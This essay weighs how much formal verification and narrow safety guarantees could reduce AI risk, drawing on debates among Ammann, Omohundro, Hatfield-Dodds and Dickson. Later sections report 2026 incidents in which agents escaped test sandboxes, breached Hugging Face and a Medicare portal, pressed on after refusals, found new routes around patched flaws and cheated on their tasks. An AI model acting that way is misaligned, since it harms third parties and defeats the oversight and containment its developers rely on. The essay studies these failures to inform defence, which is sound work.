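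In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann acknowledges that domains affect one another and says that modellers have to treat these interactions as uncertainty. This is sound but can severely limit when an AI system is allowed to operate. In the earlier example, faults could cause an imbalance of 3% and the controller's own commands another 2%. If the cars might add 10% at any time, the grid's engineers have to assume 15%. Under the same rule for handing over to the backup, the AI controller could then run the grid only when the frequency was above 50.06 hertz, which would rarely happen because the normal frequency is 50.

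A better remedy is an assume-guarantee contract. The engineers of each system state what they assume about its surroundings and what they guarantee in return. They then prove that the guarantees together make every assumption true. Here the grid's engineers could cut the controller's share of the imbalance from 2% to 1% and give the cars the other 1%, which is 100 megawatts, or 10,000 cars. The company would have to start its 100,000 cars in at least ten groups and wait after each group until the grid had restored its balance. If that takes five minutes, the last group starts 45 minutes after the first. The total imbalance then stays within 5%, and both guarantees hold.

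Such contracts can become circular. Suppose the chargers switch off when the grid's frequency drops too low. The company can then limit sudden changes in demand only if the grid keeps its frequency up, which the grid can do only if demand doesn't change too suddenly. Both guarantees could therefore fail at once. Engineers can avoid this by reasoning in small steps of time. They show that both systems start in a safe state, and that each one's guarantee for the next tenth of a second relies only on what the other has done so far. By induction, both guarantees continue to hold.

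A contract covers only the interactions somebody has thought of. A second charging company and heat pumps may respond to the same midnight price. Every charger may restart at once after a power cut. The mobile network that carries the company's commands may need electricity from the grid. Among 1,000 systems there are 499,500 pairs, and some problems arise only when three or more systems interact.

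Engineers can limit each system's contribution to a shared quantity, such as the total imbalance. For 1,000 systems, this takes only 1,000 limits per quantity, instead of a contract for each pair. But engineers have to know which quantities matter, because contracts about imbalance don't limit voltage. Somebody also has to reduce the existing limits whenever a new company joins, and make sure that equipment without a contract can't use up the margin.

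Software engineers can make a much more complete list of interactions. On the seL4 kernel, programs can affect each other only through granted permissions, apart from effects the proofs don't cover, such as timing. Electric cars charging on a grid share wires, prices and weather, and nothing isolates them the way a kernel isolates programs. The nearest equivalent is a physical limit, such as a random delay built into every charger. It would still work if an attacker took over the company's servers, as long as the attacker couldn't change the chargers.

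The small risks that remain in each guarantee accumulate. If each of 1,000 applications has a 0.1% chance per year of failing because its model is wrong, and the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail in a given year. To guarantee that this chance stays below 1%, even if the failures are related, engineers would need to keep each application's annual risk of failure below one in 100,000. Narrow guarantees can therefore combine into a broader one, but each has to be much stronger than it would need to be alone.

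### Turning a tool into an agent

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would keep to narrow applications even if the guarantees fitted together. Some advocates want to rely on tool AI, which answers specified requests and doesn't pursue goals of its own. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he calls this "basically an unstable proposal" because once somebody releases a tool, somebody else will ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program can carry out the commands, report the result to the tool and ask again, so he concludes that a tool and an agent differ only by "a trivial for-loop".

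Omohundro replied in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that people don't need AI with uncontrolled agency. He thinks an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could do just as well on any problem humans want solved. He doesn't deny that somebody could turn a powerful tool into an agent, and says his work is about this danger. The danger would be easier to manage if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. But he cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and Microsoft's rStar-Math as signs that even tiny models on mobile phones may cause harm. He therefore wants to protect the infrastructure that an AI could act on.

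This is a good answer for a robot with a gatekeeper, because every command has to pass the check even if somebody puts the AI in a loop. The specification must cover sequences of commands, as black-box simplex does, since two commands that are harmless separately can together shut down a water plant.

But the same loop can also send emails, hire people and open bank accounts, and nobody has a formal specification for what the recipients of an email might do. Omohundro's answer works only where gatekeepers already protect whatever the AI can affect. Anyone who downloads an open model can also ignore the rule that it accept only formal problems. So Hatfield-Dodds is right that releasing only tools wouldn't keep AI from acting as an agent, but a gatekeeper on dangerous equipment is still just as useful.

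His other objection is that verified tools are uncompetitive. He is happy to use explicit software where it does a job better than machine learning, but he expects that people will still want general AI for some tasks. Omohundro answers that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a neural network can search for the solution as long as a checker can verify the result.

Omohundro's claim about any problem humans want solved seems right for scheduling power stations or designing a circuit, where the solution can be much easier to check than to find. But the claim is much too broad, because there is no formal statement of the right answer to check against when translating a letter or understanding speech. Drexler's translation service is a simple counterexample.

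Drexler argues that competition in markets and on battlefields can push people to give AI tactical control because it demands fast reactions. They have less incentive to give up strategic decisions, he says, because these have higher stakes and depend less on speed, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. This division suits narrow guarantees quite well. Engineers can often list the states and build a backup for fast, repetitive control of a machine, and people could keep the slow decisions. It works less well for a company that makes thousands of small decisions a day, none important enough for a manager to review.

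### How much work could anyone check?

A commenter asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work is formally checkable, which would require a proof that each answer is both correct and unique. That share is probably small, because most design and nearly all writing don't meet this standard.

Proofs can cover more kinds of work if they only have to rule out particular harms. Nobody can formally specify a good sales report, but engineers could prove that the AI writing it can't pay out more than £100 a day from the company's account. The report could still mislead its readers, because the guarantee would only cover payments from the account.

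How tasks fit together also matters. A software project might include talking to the customer, choosing the features, writing the code and training the staff. If a project has ten steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of being formally checkable, only about 35% of such projects would be checkable from start to finish. People can do the remaining steps themselves, but a competitor that gives the whole project to a general agent saves that time.

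Companies' use of AI in 2025 and 2026 suggests that they value this convenience. Programming ought to be the best case for formal checking, because a program is already a formal text. Yet popular coding agents take a request in ordinary language, edit the files and run some tests, and their users rarely write a formal specification first. Lack of proving ability is only part of the reason, since the best model in the 2025 vericoding experiments could solve most of the Dafny tasks when given a specification. ARIA's decision to drop its machine-learning award because of progress in general models seems to reflect the same preference for convenience.

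This evidence shows what people choose when nobody requires a proof, not how much work they could check if a regulator or an insurer insisted. Aircraft makers, for example, accept expensive checks that few other manufacturers would pay for voluntarily. A requirement limited to AI that directly controls dangerous equipment would affect a small part of the economy, so the objection that it is uncompetitive would be much weaker. But it would not cover the general agents that write code, send emails and spend money, which worry the critics most.

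## How much of the overall risk narrow guarantees could remove

Narrow guarantees could limit the damage general agents can do, even if those agents keep operating without proofs. This is a different aim from making the agents themselves safe. Suppose an agent might try to stop both pumps at a town's water plant. Its developers could make it safe by training it never to try. Engineers at the plant could instead verify controls that keep at least one pump running, whatever commands arrive.

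The engineers' approach works no matter who built the agent. It protects the plant from a stolen model, a model that anyone can download, and a human attacker. But the agent is just as dangerous to everything else.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers AI systems that may be able to manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers and spread like malware, or do research that improves their own abilities. Secure software would make it harder for them to spread but would do little about manipulation. She argues that securing power, water and transport would prevent large-scale havoc while people deal with the other problems of advanced AI.

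### Is better security a form of AI safety?

Hatfield-Dodds agrees that improving "the sorry state of software security" would be great, and thinks AI might make this possible by changing the economics of writing and maintaining software. But in a comment on Ammann's post, he called this "not really an AI safety agenda". He later added that it can be part of one, and pointed back to his complaint about the switch between narrow and general claims. He disputes that secure software can do what people wanted provable safety to do.

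One commenter replied that security isn't a direct safety agenda but helps with AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a possibly hostile AI so that people can use it without trusting it. This is a good reply, because an AI that can escape through a bug in its container isn't under control. A verified container would therefore make a recognized safety method more reliable.

Another commenter imagined a company building an AI that is reasonably well aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and powerful enough to help them slow the world's progress towards superintelligence. If somebody steals a copy and uses it to speed that progress up, the plan fails even though the AI was safe in its developers' hands. The commenter thought the leading companies were nowhere near able to stop a determined government from stealing their models, and concluded that computer security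 is "inescapably connected to AI safety". Another reply pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on wanting a slowdown.

The argument applies to any safeguard outside the model's weights, because a thief gets the weights without it. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, provides evidence that such safeguards matter. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked infrastructure in that kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, but a thief would have no reason to keep either.

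Verified software can stop only some thefts of model weights, because an employee can still copy them and an attacker can log in with a stolen password. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many thefts would depend on a software flaw. Protecting weights also matters less if an equally capable model is free to download, and ARIA has already abandoned the hypothesis that dangerous models might stay out of public reach. If they don't, protecting the best private models only gains time until open models catch up, though that time could still be valuable if defenders use it to secure other systems.

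### A simple model of the reduction

A formula helps to separate the disagreements:

risk removed = *s* × *c* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

The inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI.

| Input | Meaning | Cautious case | Hopeful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Share of the total risk that passes through systems engineers could verify | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *c* | Part of that share covered by systems they actually verify | 0.5 | 0.9 |
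| *e* | Effectiveness of the proof, as the part of the covered harm that it blocks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *d* | Share of the blocked harm that takes another route | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Risk removed | | About 8% | About 39% |

In the cautious case, 30 of every 100 units of risk pass through systems that engineers could verify, and the systems they do verify account for 15. The proofs block 13.5 units, but 5.4 of those take another route, so total risk falls by 8.1 units. In the hopeful case, the proofs cover 54 units and block 48.6, but about 9.7 of those take another route, so total risk falls by about 39 units.

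If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10%, narrow guarantees would lower it to about 9.2% in the cautious case and 6.1% in the hopeful one. Even the smaller reduction could justify a large research programme. But in both cases most of the risk remains, so people would still need to make the AI itself safer.

Better proofs would lower the overall risk only slightly further. If every proof in the cautious case worked perfectly, the reduction would rise from 8.1% to 9%. Verifying all the suitable systems, with proofs no better than before, would double the 8.1% to 16.2%. This favours making verification easy and widespread over perfecting it in a few places.

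Advocates and critics disagree most about *s*. Dickson thinks most of the serious threats are too hard to model, which suggests a low value. Omohundro looks for a machine that is needed to cause the harm and that engineers can verify. Dickson would leave an engineered virus out of *s*, but Omohundro would include it because the attacker needs a DNA synthesis machine, which engineers could restrict to Omohundro's whitelist.

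Both can be right about what is provable. They disagree about how often a threat has to pass through such a machine. If attackers can find one old synthesis machine without the safeguard, Omohundro's higher value of *s* comes with a higher value of *d*.

They also have reasons to disagree about *c*. Ammann hopes that AI will make verification cheap enough to use widely, while Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a working demonstration first. Omohundro told one critic that society probably won't replace its insecure controllers for power grids, trains and satellites until a major event forces it to. He expects the necessary change to come only after large-scale attacks using AI have begun, and wants engineers to have detailed plans ready by then. If he is right, *c* will be low during the first attacks, even if it later reaches 0.9.

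The effectiveness of a proof is less controversial for a small piece of software than for a physical system, where the model of the system may leave out something important. A proof can also become less effective over time. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because engineers keep changing the systems and can accidentally open a gap.

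### When most of the risk lies elsewhere

Dickson's example of Mars missions has a low *s*, with software accounting for about 20% of the failure risk. About half of all Mars missions have failed. If engineers eliminated every software failure and nothing else went wrong on the missions they saved, the failure rate would fall from 50% to 40%, a 20% reduction in risk.

Even this is too optimistic, because a mission saved from a software bug can still fail for other reasons. Out of 100 missions, 10 fail because of software and 40 for other reasons. If the ten saved missions are as likely to fail for other reasons as the remaining 90 were, then 40/90 of the ten, or about 4.4 missions, still fail. So *d* is about 0.44, and perfect software removes only about 11% of the failures. This happens without anyone looking for another route, because the other dangers were already there.

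These numbers don't give the value of *s* for AI. A spacecraft has to deal with heat, dust and hard ground, whereas an AI agent starts out inside a computer and usually needs other computers to do anything, so *s* is probably well above a fifth for cyberattacks. Dickson agrees that verifying code is worthwhile, particularly if AI systems will soon run power plants and water treatment. But his figures are a reason not to assume that a system full of computers fails mainly because of its software.

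### How attackers respond to partial protection

In practice *d* depends on *c*, although the formula treats the four inputs as separate. Suppose an attacker wants to cut off the water in one of ten towns and doesn't care which. If engineers verify five of the towns' ten water plants, the attacker can choose one of the other five. If they verify nine, the attacker can still choose the tenth. The attacker has to give up on water plants only when engineers have verified all ten, so almost all the benefit comes at the end.

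If the attacker needs a particular target, however, securing that target helps immediately. For example, only one company may hold the weights of a certain model. This is a reason to start with systems for which attackers have no easy substitute, such as the storage for the most capable models. It also suggests that a half-finished programme for ordinary infrastructure could achieve less than the cautious case implies, at least against attackers who can choose their targets.

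Verification could also increase the risk in a way the formula leaves out. ARIA hopes verification will make AI safe to use in domains that currently need human oversight. If operators remove that oversight because they have a proof, more of their decisions will depend on the AI and on the proof's assumptions. This may be worthwhile where the proof covers the main dangers, but a water company that has proved only that its firewall works still has reason to monitor its pumps.

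### An AI outside the protected infrastructure

One of Omohundro's critics argued that protecting infrastructure could only ever be a partial solution, because an AI might act outside all of it. For example, the AI might build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, underground or away from Earth. It would need fairly good robots to start with, and could then expand using machines that build more machines.

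Omohundro agreed that a hidden AI was a "potentially huge" problem. He has designs for a final state in which every AI runs on one proven infrastructure, but he thinks the period before then is the most dangerous. For that period, he suggested networks of sensors that provably reveal nothing unless they detect a situation specified in advance. Countries might accept these sensors in a treaty because they could detect a hidden AI without exposing other secrets. He admitted he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

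In the critic's scenario, a hidden AI would need chips, electricity and materials, and would probably have to get them from existing suppliers at first. Verified systems could make this harder and slower. But a less ambitious AI doesn't need to go underground if it can rent a server from a company with weak security. The sensors would also work only where governments agreed to install them.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how capable the AI is. If it is so good at finding alternatives that *d* is 0.9, and everything else matches the hopeful case, the risk removed falls from 39% to about 5%. This supports Ammann's decision to limit her claim to AI below a certain level of ability. It also means that narrow guarantees are weakest against the superintelligent AI that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to control in 2023.

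### Persuading people instead of breaking software

An AI can also get around a proof by persuading somebody. Nobody can predict what a chatbot's readers will do with its answers. Dickson adds that the harm may be impossible to define, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

A commenter who had studied program synthesis, in which computers write programs from specifications, strongly expected that Ammann's approach would not handle AI that exploits human psychology. Ammann accepts much of this by excluding chatbots, but someone else's AI can still manipulate the staff of a verified power station.

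Omohundro wants to protect "social mechanisms", as well as hardware and software, from manipulation. This is possible where the mechanism has formal rules. For example, engineers could prove that a voting system counts every valid vote once and that nobody can change a vote afterwards. But they couldn't prove that nobody had deceived the voters as they formed their opinions, and such deception is probably the greater concern about persuasive AI.

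Australian figures show that deception can be a bigger problem than faulty software. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the national health insurance system, reported seven data breaches from malicious or criminal acts in 2022–23 and 82 in 2024–25. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, these mainly involved customers who gave personal information and login details to someone posing as the agency. A proof about the agency's software would not have stopped these breaches. The figures don't measure how much harm the breaches did or how many involved AI.

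A proof can still limit what somebody can do after being deceived. If the water plant's controls always keep one pump running, an AI gains less by tricking an operator. To stop every pump, it would have to deceive the engineers who can change the rule. This is an improvement if there are only a few such engineers and each change needs several of them to agree. But the proof doesn't prevent the engineers from being deceived, and an AI that persuades people to vote for a dangerous policy doesn't need access to the plant.

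### What went wrong at Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems without authorization in several incidents that companies later described publicly. These incidents help show which failures a proof could cover and whether a blocked agent tries something else. They can't be used to measure *s*, because the companies found most of them by searching their records for unauthorized computer access, and such a search would probably miss harm through persuasion.

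In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work inside a sealed environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to their tasks. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

This had several causes. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, both in a service that supplied software packages inside the test environment and at Hugging Face. They also used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Limits were also missing. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package service, and the agents used these to exchange messages without exploiting any flaw.

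Engineers could have covered the flaws in the package service with a proof that no series of requests could let an agent reach the internet except through an approved connection. The service is a reasonable candidate for verification because it receives only digital requests and can refuse any it doesn't recognize. A similar proof could have covered the flaws at Hugging Face, but it would have involved a much larger system.

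The exposed credentials are a harder problem because a verified login system would have accepted them, just as the verified firewall accepts commands from an operator's stolen account. To prevent the messages, the engineers would also have needed to specify that agents must not communicate. The seL4 developers' proof of secrecy suggests that a system can be proved to meet such a requirement, but the engineers would have had to think of the requirement themselves.

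The incident is also unusually good evidence about *d*. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the package service, OpenAI took the compromised version offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and were using a separate, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Fixing individual flaws had barely delayed them, whereas a proof would have excluded every flaw of the relevant kind, including the unknown one they used.

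Even so, the agents might have had another route. OpenAI deliberately gave some of its other agents limited internet access, and in May some of them used that access and exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A proof that the limited access followed its rules wouldn't have prevented this if the rules allowed such requests. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May incident to the July break-in.

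OpenAI also treats the incident as a failure of alignment. Some tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. Messages from other agents then drew some of them further from their assigned work. A verified boundary could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, which would have been valuable in this incident. But they would have been just as inclined to cheat, and so would have remained a danger in any environment with a weaker boundary.

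### An open connection at Anthropic's partner

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester who checked a few hundred at random would very probably have missed all six.

The main cause was a configuration error. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the secret information it had to find. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

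A proof about the software's code would not have helped, because the machines were doing what their settings allowed. Engineers could instead have tried to prove from the settings that no test machine had a path to the internet. That proof would have needed an accurate description of both Anthropic's network and its partner's, and the two companies had already misunderstood each other on this point. They could have found the open connection more easily by trying to reach the internet from the test machines before the tests began. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

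In one case, Claude published a harmful software package in a public registry, and it ran on 15 real systems. The registry accepts packages from the public, so a proof that it worked correctly would not have excluded this one. It would have needed a rule against harmful packages, which is much harder to state than a rule about who may log in. (The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour.)

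The models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real but continued. Mythos 5 considered that they might be real, but wrongly convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. But once the connection was open, whether the attack continued depended on the model's judgement, which shows why protecting systems can't fully replace work on the AI.

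### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent did obtain aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

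This time, a software flaw and missing limits both contributed. The flaw let the agent get past the public part of the website without an account. The agent also ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it continued after the website refused some of its requests.

A proof could have covered the website's flaw. The site had a simple purpose, so its specification could have stated that a member of the public may request certain reports and do nothing else. OpenAI could also have used a gatekeeper that let the agent contact only approved websites, but this site might well have been approved because it was a public source of the statistics the agent needed. To rule out the break-in, the gatekeeper would then have needed to distinguish normal requests from harmful ones, which is difficult without knowing the site's flaws.

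The practical obstacle is *c*. The portal was an old system with no sensitive personal data, so it would have been near the bottom of any list of systems to verify. The responsible minister asked for the statistics to be moved to a newer, better-protected government website, which is surely cheaper than proving the old one correct. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Ordinary maintenance might therefore have prevented it.

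The agent had first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, and turned to the Medicare portal when that failed. This is only one case, but it resembles the example of the ten water plants, because protection at one website didn't stop the agent from trying a more weakly protected one.

### Whether defenders would use the extra time

Narrow guarantees could also reduce risk by delaying an attack, provided somebody notices the first attempt. In the cautious case, 40% of the harm that proofs block still happens by another route. If the delay gave defenders a one-in-five chance of closing that route in time, *d* would fall from 0.4 to 0.32, and the risk removed would rise from 8.1% to 9.2%.

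OpenAI had more than six weeks' warning before the Hugging Face break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to the activity, but they decided they didn't need to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Six more weeks would probably have achieved little without a better way to report and act on such signals.

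Other defenders didn't know that anything had happened. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations that its models had attacked, and neither had detected the activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August but didn't notify the Australian agency by email until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without it.

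OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. It says it is spending over $500,000 a day using AI to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Faster detection and prompt notification would give defenders time in many systems that nobody will formally verify soon, so they may be a better first investment than verification for most organizations.

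But monitoring helps only if someone responds, whereas a proof can prevent a breach even when nobody is watching. The agent got into the Medicare portal between four and five in the morning, Australian time. If engineers had verified the portal against the right specification, it would have refused the request without anyone having to read an alert.
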